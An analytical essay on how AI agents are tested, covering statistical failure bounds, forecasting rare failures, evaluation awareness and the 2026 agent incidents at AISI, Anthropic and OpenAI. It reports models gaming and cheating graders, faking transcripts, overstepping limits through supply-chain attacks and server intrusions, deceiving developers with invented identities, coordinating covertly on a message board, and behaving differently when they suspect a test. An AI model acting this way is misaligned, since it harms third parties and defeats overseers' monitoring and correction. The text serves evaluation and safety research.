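The 3/n rule assumes that each run is an independent draw from the situations the agent will face, but test runs often aren't independent. If testers run an agent ten times on each of 30 tasks, and it always handles a given task the same way, the 300 runs provide only 30 observations. The upper bound is then almost 10% rather than 1%. Real agents vary somewhat between attempts, so the right figure usually lies in between. Anthropic ran into this problem when it questioned Mythos 5 at chosen points in its transcript. It noted that more samples from the same points would add little precision because the answers were so strongly correlated.

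The test tasks may also differ from those in real use. A clean record on a thousand coding tasks gives no statistical bound on the failure rate of an agent that handles customers' payments. Even when the tasks are similar overall, the test may lack a rare kind of input that causes most of the harm. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of an input that comes up once in a hundred million prompts. A test with a million prompts would probably not include it, but a product that receives ten billion would encounter it about a hundred times.

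Users looking for failures can repeat a request that the model refused. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much this helps. They sent 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five fairly small models with public weights. One of these, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when they sampled one answer to each, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when they sampled 10,000.

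Rewording a request can matter as much as repeating it. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 versions of each request, without trying to make them more effective. One rewording of a question about spreading xenophobia raised the estimated chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. A determined user needs only one such wording and can keep using it. The models were tested without classifiers, so the figures don't carry over to a commercial product, but testing each question only once can still miss wordings that produce harmful answers.

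Agents that share information can turn one failure into many. If 1,000 agents each have a one in 10,000 chance per day of finding a way out of their sandbox, there is about a 10% chance on any given day that at least one finds it. Usually only one would escape if the agents work alone, but all 1,000 might if they share notes. Testing one agent at a time wouldn't reveal this difference. Agents can also affect each other without a deliberate channel. During one of the attacks on a real company, Claude Opus 4.7 found user accounts that Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left there.

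Finally, the calculation assumes that testers notice every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were before interpreting a result of zero. If testers notice only half of an agent's failures, the bound from 300 clean runs doubles to about 2%.

### Forecasting failures that the test did not find

Testers can rarely run a model millions of times, so some researchers try to learn more from each run. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) proposed a method based on how close a model comes to failing. For each test query, they estimate how often the model would give a harmful answer if someone sent the query repeatedly. A query that has so far produced only refusals might still have a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer.

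They convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores. They then plot these against the logarithm of the share of test queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, gives reasons to expect these points to lie close to a straight line. If S is the share of queries above a given score, the line is log S = a × score + b. Extending it to S = 1/n forecasts the score of the worst of n queries, even if n is much larger than the number of test queries.

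Suppose, using invented numbers, that the worst query in 100 has a one in a million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third. A straight line on this scale means the exponent shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in queries. The worst query in 10,000 would then have about a one in 460 chance, and the worst in 100,000 about one in 60. A test that asked 1,000 of these queries once each would almost certainly have come out clean.

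Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000, and their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were that close. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates, and the method underestimated 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

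A factor of ten is a large error for a release decision, but a rough forecast is more useful than knowing only that the tests found no failures. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same help. In a smaller experiment with full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method predicted correctly 75% of the time when the worst query would produce harmful instructions more than half the time. The researchers also forecast choices such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, but only on multiple-choice questions, which are very different from the tasks of an agent with a command line.

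The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution and that attackers don't adapt. Jones and colleagues also checked it only on deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test. Extrapolating from 1,000 queries to billions would go far beyond that range.

Schwarzer and Niekum found that the forecasts can fail badly on real prompts. They used toxic prompts that people had sent to chatbots and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was about 60 times too low. If the test contains no example of the most dangerous kind of prompt, the forecast reflects only the milder kinds.

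Their remedy is to train the model so that its results on a small "test" set of tasks predict its results on a large "deployment" set. During training, they repeatedly split a large pool of tasks into these two sets. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, a password game and a grid with hidden traps. The improvement on the toxic prompts was smaller. Developers would presumably need examples of the rare inputs for the training, so the method offers less protection against a kind of input that nobody has anticipated.

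Angell and colleagues developed a way to estimate each query's probability of producing a harmful answer with fewer samples. If that probability is one in 10,000, 500 ordinary samples have only about a 5% chance of including a harmful answer. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then corrected for the change. A harmful answer that was 1,000 times more likely in the altered model counted as a thousandth of a failure. This let them estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

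Angell and colleagues also used these estimates to forecast the worst case on unseen queries. The results were good, but the task was easier than the one Jones and colleagues had set. The unseen set was little more than twice the size of the test set, and both contained rewordings from the same pool of 309 requests. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and they tried it only on single exchanges.

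Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use a method that doesn't require access to a model's weights. They start with ordinary samples, keep the most extreme, generate similar prompts, and repeat. If each of three rounds keeps the top tenth, the remaining behaviour has a probability of about one in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). They tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and could estimate how often models produced extremely long or repetitive answers with as few as 200 evaluations. But the prompts come from an artificial distribution, and the researchers say their results don't estimate how often the behaviour happens in real use.

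### When the answer depends on the scoring rule

More runs don't help if testers can't agree on what counts as a success. METR (2026) had this problem when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a task takes people when the model can complete it half the time. The measurement uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

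METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
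|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The middle estimate is so uncertain because discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

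A run in which Sol cheated doesn't show whether it could have done the task honestly, so counting the run as a failure may understate Sol's ability, and counting it as a success may overstate it. The cheating is also evidence about whether Sol follows rules, but METR cautions that prompts and task wording can also affect how often Sol cheats.

### Proving presence and proving absence

One genuine success is enough to prove that a model has a capability. When Mythos Preview first finished AISI's simulated network, it showed that it could do so under those conditions. The wide range around its success rate of 3 in 10 reflects uncertainty only about how often it would succeed. An attacker may not need a high success rate, since a 30% chance per attempt gives about a 97% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts.

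No finite number of failures can prove that a capability is absent. Ten failures in ten attempts would still be consistent with a success rate of up to 26%, and that bound applies only to the setup the testers used. If the token limit is too low, as it was for GPT-5.5 on one of AISI's tasks, more runs give a more precise estimate of the success rate at that limit, but they don't show what attackers with bigger budgets could do.

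A claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability therefore needs other support, such as evidence that it fails at much easier versions of the task even with expert help. METR concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, basing this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities rather than on the time horizon. The inference is reasonable, but its strength depends on Sol following that trend.

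The same asymmetry applies to bad behaviour, and a model might also hide it. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's cheating was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch more serious misbehaviour. METR said it could become more concerned if future models showed far less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to evade detection. In METR's view, a traditional pre-release test cannot rule this out, because checking requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

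## Do agents behave in tests as they do in real use?

A bound on an agent's failure rate applies to real use only if the agent behaves there as it did in the test. Its behavior may differ because the test and real use have different tools, length, stakes, users or safeguards. The model may also recognize that it is, or may be, in a test and act differently as a result. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness.

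### Differences between the test and real use

Small differences in a test's set-up can change its result a lot. For GPT-6 Astra's system card, OpenAI put agents into simulated workplace applications, such as email and sales software, and gave them ambiguous instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak, 18.8% of the time. When OpenAI added a policy that tells the agent when to stop and ask the user, the rate fell to 8.0%. Users get that policy by default, so a test without it would have more than doubled Sol's apparent failure rate. Astra's rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0% with the policy, so testers can't use one standard correction to turn test results into figures for real use.

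An agent's behavior can also depend on what it knows about the stakes. Apollo Research gave Astra a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, and Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. In another 20,000 runs, Apollo explained in the prompt how inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare, and Astra falsified nothing. A tester who had used only the second prompt would have found no falsification.

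Real users answer an agent's questions, whereas an agent that asks for permission in an automated test may get a canned reply. Testers can list differences like this and, with enough time, remove some. An agent's awareness that it is being tested is harder to deal with, because testers may not know which detail revealed the test.

### Why more runs of the same test don't help

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent fails at 1% of the tasks it classifies as real and at none of those it classifies as tests. It classifies 99% of tests correctly, but mistakes 5% of real tasks for tests. Its failure rate is then 0.01 × 1% = 0.01% in tests and 0.95 × 1% = 0.95% in real use, which is 95 times as high.

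A tester would expect to see one failure in 10,000 runs. A million runs would produce about 100, enough to estimate the 0.01% failure rate quite precisely, but that estimate would still be wrong about real use by a factor of 95. More runs reduce random error but not this error, because the model can recognise the thousandth copy of a test as easily as the first.

Apollo found 17 false labels in 10,000 runs of Astra, which puts the true rate under those conditions between about 0.10% and 0.27%, a narrow range. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in an evaluation in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo, which had only three days for the work, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

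### How researchers measure awareness

The simplest method is to show a model the transcript of a conversation or an agent's run and ask whether it came from a test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues did this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), with nine leading models and 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The usual score, AUROC, is the chance that the model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. It ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect judgement. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best scores in the 2025 study were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent transcripts.

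Li and colleagues, who include two AISI researchers, built an updated benchmark with 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The newest model in each Anthropic, OpenAI and Google family did best. The 2025 study used different transcripts, so the rise from its 0.83 to 0.89 isn't evidence of a trend.

They also found two ways to get the measurement wrong. One is to use the same questions for every model, because a question that brings out awareness in one may bring out little in another. They therefore chose up to five questions for each model separately. The other is to ignore which models produced the real transcripts. Every model they tried as a judge rated Claude's transcripts as more like real use than those of GPT or Gemini models, so a careless mix can change which model seems most aware.

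These scores measure whether a model can recognize a test when asked. To see whether it does so unprompted during a test, researchers also search its chain of thought for remarks about being tested. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% over an experimental training run. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a rise from 20% to 80% during training, according to Li and colleagues. They also cite work on OpenAI's o3, which began to reason about how it would be graded purely as a result of training for capability, so developers can produce awareness without meaning to.

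Counting how often models mention being tested gives only a minimum for how often they recognize a test. Models that don't reason in text before answering mention tests less than 1% of the time, but they don't obviously behave as though they were unaware of them. The count may become less useful for newer models, since OpenAI found that Astra can do far more than earlier models without writing down any reasoning.

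### Does awareness change what models do?

A model that is aware it is being tested may behave well because it expects to be graded, or badly because it thinks its actions have no consequences. In a capability test, it may underperform on purpose or exploit its knowledge of how such tests work.

The best evidence that awareness has an effect comes from studies of models' internal states. Researchers first train a probe, a simple statistical test, to distinguish test prompts from real ones using only the numbers inside the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in each of six models, the probe at the best layer scored above 0.7 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. All six models therefore carry some internal trace of the difference.

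A probe alone can't show whether the model uses this trace, so researchers strengthen or suppress the trace while the model works on the same task. Li and colleagues cite several studies, including Anthropic's, in which doing so changed safety-relevant behaviour. Testers could use the same method on a model that behaved well in a test. If the model misbehaves more once they suppress its awareness of being tested, its earlier good behaviour was partly a response to the test.

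One drawback of this method is that suppressing one pattern may disturb others, so the altered model may behave differently for reasons unrelated to whether it suspects a test. The probe may also have learned to detect exam-like formatting rather than anything like a belief about being tested. Finally, the method requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders rarely have.

The chain of thought provides weaker evidence. OpenAI had another model search Astra's reasoning for "oversight gaming", in which a model acts on its thoughts about grading or monitoring in a way that undermines the test. OpenAI cautions that the other model's judgement relies on interpreting the chain of thought and cannot establish what caused the behaviour. In the very hard hacking tasks where Astra never attacked a planted decoy, much of its reasoning about the test was about whether the task was deliberately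 impossible. Astra might have been more careful because it suspected a trick, or it might have ignored the decoy anyway.

OpenAI also compared the models after excluding tasks where either one mentioned being in a test. Across all tasks in its simulation of internal Codex work, Astra had 34 serious flags, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. With those tasks excluded, Astra had about 57% fewer. Voiced awareness therefore doesn't explain Astra's better record, though unvoiced awareness still might.

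### AISI's out-of-scope test of GPT-6 Astra

In AISI's test of Astra, awareness of being tested may have made the model behave worse. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) describes simulations of difficult hacking tests in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. AISI wanted to see whether Astra would stick to its assigned target or attack outside systems to get the answer, for example through a supply-chain attack, which corrupts software that the target relies on. Other language models generated the response to every command, so there was no real network for Astra to harm.

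Many of the simulations began in the middle of a task. AISI gave Astra a summary of earlier work, like the one a scaffold writes when the prompt gets too long. This let AISI study the late stages of a long task without running the early ones, and control what Astra knew about its situation. AISI mostly ran Astra at maximum reasoning effort, with access to its full chain of thought and with the cyber safeguards off.

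Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Astra invented identities to deceive developers, posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code to open-source projects.

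OpenAI's system card includes some of AISI's earlier findings, among them a check on runs that were especially likely to go wrong. Astra thought about what was in scope in every one of these runs and still often went beyond it. It tried to ask for permission 81% of the time, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval even when it had recognised the reply as automated. A person could have told Astra to stop, but people often leave agents to work alone, and an unattended agent might get no better answer than AISI's automated reply.

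The test shows that Astra, without its cyber safeguards, will sometimes attack outside systems in a simulation without being asked. The comparison with Sol is useful, but completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, so part of the gap may reflect Astra's greater ability. OpenAI's decoy test ranked the two models in the opposite order, so a model's tendency to act outside its permitted limits seems to depend heavily on the details of the situation, such as which forbidden system it can reach.

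The 29.2% figure is how often Astra attacked in a simulation that AISI built around cases in which models had already gone wrong. To estimate how often the released product attacks people, you would multiply how often such a situation arises, how often Astra attacks when it does, and how often the safeguards miss the attack. AISI estimated only the second of these, and only in simulation. If the situation arose in one task in 100,000, Astra attacked at the same 29.2% rate, and the safeguards stopped 90% of attacks, about one attack would get through in every 3.4 million tasks. AISI thinks the cyber safeguards would probably have blocked much of the behaviour, but it didn't run the test with them on.

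The rate also depends on the instructions. In AISI's earlier results, Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Help Net Security's headline, "despite being told not to", therefore fits the rare attacks after clearer instructions better than the 29.2%. It is unclear why the later 29.2% is so much higher than the earlier 12%. AISI made its simulation more realistic after the earlier testing, which may partly explain the difference. The two figures may also measure slightly different things.

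AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its results. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it has worked out that the targets are fake, the test is much weaker evidence of what it would do to real targets.

However, models can misjudge whether their environment is real. In earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated, then acted outside their scope. An agent that attacks systems it believes are simulated is still dangerous if those beliefs are unreliable. Based on the transcripts and those incidents, AISI concluded that Astra could possibly attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation. In October, it published a follow-up study of why Mythos 5 had behaved this way.

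### Tests built from real traffic

AISI had to invent its scenarios, but a developer can start from what its users have actually asked. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. Its researchers take ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated grader checks the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and a separate audit looks for new ones. After the release, the researchers run the same grader on real conversations with the new model to see how accurate their forecast was.

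They first compared awareness in real conversations and in conventional tests, using GPT-5.2:

| Measure | Conventional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| The model, when asked, classifies the record as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Its reasoning mentions being in an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Its reasoning mentions grading or oversight | 0.84–76% | 0.12% |

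Conventional tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". In the simulated conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones. This is a large improvement, but GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations from its own traffic, which is easier to do convincingly than continuing another model's.

The forecasts were useful but uneven. Williams and colleagues studied about 1.3 million conversations from four releases and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When the real frequency of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. In the categories where they could compare it with OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts, the method was right 92% of the time and the usual test was right 54% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, the method did no better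 overall than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model.

The least accurate prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the software that generated the test replies and the software that ran the product. They estimate that the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5 if the two had matched perfectly.

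Agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on files and services that may have changed since the original task. Williams and colleagues used another language model to imitate the tools. They gave this model the original record, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to some network services. They showed a judge model one real and one simulated run and asked it which was real. The judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

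OpenAI used this approach for Astra's internal coding tasks, with less success. The judge mistook the simulated run for a real one 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI puts more weight on the judge's result than on the awareness rates, because several models had produced the original traffic. Even so, a model may recognize a simulation as a test when its predecessor did not, so testers need to measure awareness again for each new model.

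The simulation did turn up misbehaviour that seems plausible in real use. When a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice, for example, it found a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages without asking. Astra was flagged for searching for credentials more often than Sol was, even though serious flags fell overall.

Even a large sample of past traffic can miss very rare failures, and old conversations provide little evidence about a product that lets users do something new. OpenAI's always-on "dots" agents, for instance, had no earlier traffic of their own to replay. The method also regenerates only one turn, so it may not show how an agent and its user would influence each other over a longer exchange. Li and colleagues found that transcripts keep traces of the model that first produced them, even after another model has rewritten the last nine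 messages. A new model might therefore detect that the earlier replies differ from its own.

Only the developer has the private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, using 100,000 conversations for each of three models. This method correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time. Its rate estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. An outside tester could therefore roughly check a chatbot using public data, but the researchers say agents would need separate validation.

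### Does realism create its own danger?

Testers can also try to make the environment convincing, which is difficult when the agent can explore. In April 2026 AISI described putting OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of a human operator, and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research. An agent that knows it is working inside a government testing body can suspect a test even when the questions don't look like an exam.

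Testing agents on real systems could address this problem, but the agents could then do real harm. In the hacking tests that led to its July incident, AISI ran the agents with live internet access and the classifiers off. OpenAI explains that internet access let the agents download tools and work under conditions closer to those of a human attacker. The software developer Simon Willison wrote that, given this combination, it was "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets. His criticism applies to any test that gives an agent a real opportunity to do harm to see whether it will.

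The best reply to this objection is to use simulated tools, which can make a test look real without real consequences. Williams and colleagues argue that letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Their simulator came close to passing as real without that risk, and AISI's September test of Astra touched no live systems. Simulation is usually the better choice for studying what a model tends to do, even though any mistake in it may reveal to the model that it is being tested.

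Using a language model to simulate the environment works less well for questions about capability. An attack might appear to succeed against a simulated server when a real one would have resisted it. To find out whether an attack works, testers need real software on isolated machines, as in AISI's cyber ranges. They must also make sure the agent can't get out of those machines.

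## What did the agent incidents of 2026 show about testing?

AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed in 2026 that agents had attacked real targets during hacking tests. In another case, OpenAI agents that seem to have been doing ordinary research got into unreleased versions of Australian government websites. Because the agents left long records, these incidents are unusually good evidence of what tests catch and how much outsiders can work out afterwards.

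### AISI's tests in July

In late July, AISI ran seven models on two cyber ranges, 122 runs in total, to compare a new range with an existing one. The models had internet access, and the developers' cyber classifiers were turned off. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of the runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
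|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

If Mythos 5 and Sol were equally likely to stray, chance would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time. But the runs were not fully independent, because one Mythos 5 agent left account details and instructions in public for other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. The clean record of the other five models is weak evidence that they rarely stray. If AISI divided the 44 runs evenly, each model had about nine, and a model that strays in more than a quarter of runs could still have a clean record over nine.

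Most of the 19 actions came from a single Mythos 5 agent. It had failed to solve the challenge as intended and mistook an unrelated open-source project for part of the target. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent submitted malicious code disguised as a bug fix and invented a second person to vouch for it. When a GitHub user pointed out that the code was malicious, the agent denied it, replaced the code with another malicious version and claimed to have corrected an accident. The maintainer rejected the code.

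Sol's one bad run was milder. The agent opened accounts with several outside services and put a hostile server on the public internet, but aimed it at the test's own target. Four Mythos 5 runs also exposed attack tools to the internet. The ten runs counted therefore varied widely in seriousness.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It admits that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases, because alert people prevented it rather than any technical barrier.

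The discovery owed a lot to luck. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, quickly found the malicious code, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But the behaviour had begun on 25 July, and nobody was watching the agents' actions in real time. If the agent had used an ordinary connection, AISI might have learned of the attack only when someone read the transcript or the maintainer complained.

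AISI gives several causes, including the agents' persistence and the difficulty of the task. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt made the task harder by leading the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. The prompt can't be the whole explanation, since in some runs an agent strayed even though it had the instructions it needed. AISI also hadn't told the agents what they must not do online, because earlier models hadn't seemed to need such instructions. It concedes that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. According to Out-Law, AISI's technical report also lists the disabled safeguards as a possible factor.

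AISI promised finer control over network access, live monitoring that can block an action, and checks that each task can be solved within the rules. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reports that AISI then decided to run future evaluations without internet access. On 1 October, AISI published a blog update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained. The Zero Energy tests in November followed the new approach. Agents that can't download tools are less realistic attackers.

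### Did Mythos 5 believe its targets were real?

In August AISI couldn't say how far the agent had thought it was in a fictional exercise. In the transcript, the agent wrote that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", but it also treated the developers it was deceiving as part of the exercise.

AISI published a follow-up study on 23 October. According to The Indian Express, the researchers gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of what it had done so far, then either let it continue or asked it whether continuing would be harmful. They also read its chain of thought and separately asked it whether the target was real.

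In some versions, the edited summary made clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the attack rate did not fall. Mythos 5 would also agree that an attack would be harmful and then attack anyway. During the attack, its reasoning usually concluded, wrongly, that the target was simulated.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) lists the model's arguments for this conclusion and explains why each fails. One argument was that every other route looked blocked, so the designers must have intended this one and must control the maintainer's account. This is circular because it assumes the attack was part of the test. Another was that the project's theme suited the exercise, but Mythos 5 had found the project by searching for that theme, so the match was not evidence.

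AISI calls this motivated reasoning, meaning that the model favours whatever conclusion lets it continue. Part of AISI's evidence is that the errors all ran in one direction, since Mythos 5 never produced a bad argument that the targets were real. I don't think this is decisive by itself. A model trained on thousands of simulated exercises could learn to assume that its targets are simulated, and its errors would then be one-sided without any motive. That assumption would not as easily explain why the model agreed that an attack would do harm and then went ahead.

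Anthropic published its own analysis the same day, based on replaying the incident from chosen points in the transcript. From one point, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays, compared with between 0% and 13% for three other models, according to Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) gives the results when Anthropic edited the evidence:

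| Point in the incident | Evidence given to Mythos 5 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | Original notes | Started the attack in 83% of replays |
| Before the attack | Warning that real people could be harmed | Started it in 13% |
| During the attack | Original transcript | Stopped in 2% |
| During the attack | Proof that the developers were real | Stopped in 5% |

Anthropic calls the effect momentum. After several steps, the agent treated its own progress notes as evidence that the plan was sound. This may also explain why AISI saw no fall in the attack rate, if its standard summary had already committed the model to the plan. In any case, a warning at the start of a task seems to help far more than the same information given later. A test that always starts an agent from scratch would not detect this difference.

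Infobae reports that Anthropic called the deception of the maintainer a severe form of dishonesty that it had never seen in its internal evaluations. Anthropic maintained that the model was pursuing only its assigned task and that the company's internal systems would have flagged the behaviour. But it accepted that the underlying failures "are not necessarily specific to cyber incidents like these". AISI studied only hacking tests, so neither analysis shows how often the same reasoning occurs in other work. AISI also cautions that the written chain of thought can't establish why the model acted as it did.

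### The attack on Hugging Face

The behaviour behind OpenAI's incident began in training. In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release, and many of their agents were supposed to work alone and offline. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that on 12 May an agent left a note for others in a shared store of software packages. Agents began using the store as a message board, and by 26 May they had also found a way through it to the internet.

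An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not know about the message board. OpenAI wiped the board only as a side effect of rebuilding the store. The company then restarted its hacking evaluations with fewer safeguards than its products have, and by 8 July the agents had a new board.

The evaluation was ExploitGym, in which an agent must use a particular weakness to break into a piece of software. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 tasks were 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that could not solve their task looked for help elsewhere, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's servers.

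Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion three days later. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, the day agents gained control of one of its research clusters. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July, ten weeks after the first note.

None of this raised any scores. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had found them. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this.

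OpenAI later searched its training records and found that complex cheating and unauthorised messages had both become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. So there were signs of the problem before the July evaluations. But OpenAI found them with a monitor it had improved using what it learned from the incident, and it is unclear whether the monitors it had in June would have found them.

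### What METR could see

OpenAI let outsiders investigate while its own inquiry was still going on. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent at the company. The two groups took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits.

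At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied almost all the transcripts of agents that had used the main board. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. The extra visits led them to revise their findings significantly, so the two-day visit originally planned would have given a poorer picture.

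They concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Around 95% were copies of the unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. Of 533 agents that had already been on the board for some hours, more than 90% joined. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but believed it would help the group.

OpenAI says a primary reason for the attack was to look up solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, since many had already concluded that their task was impossible. Hiding the answers better would not have removed that motive.

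Agents can fake the transcripts that investigations of this kind depend on. At least 20% of the agents were interested in falsifying their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, in which the agent appeared to run one command while running another. All the fakes the investigators found were small trials, and the agents said they were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people, but more skilful fakes would have been harder to find. The copy of the message board also dates from 20 July, by which time agents had enough access to delete messages, although the investigators think it unlikely that they did.

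OpenAI set the period the investigation covered, which ended on 13 July and left out the six days in which agents took over part of OpenAI's own network. Those days may be the most important for judging whether a developer can contain its agents. The investigators also did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things, or whether OpenAI's repairs were adequate.

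They could not run the main model, which OpenAI had also blocked its own researchers from using. They could read what the agents had written, but they could not change one piece of evidence and see whether the agents behaved differently. AISI and Anthropic did run that kind of test with Mythos 5.

There was also far too much text for people to read, so the investigators left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Sol made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it did not make clear that an agent's conduct was plainly malicious. The investigators saw no sign that Sol had lied to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed.

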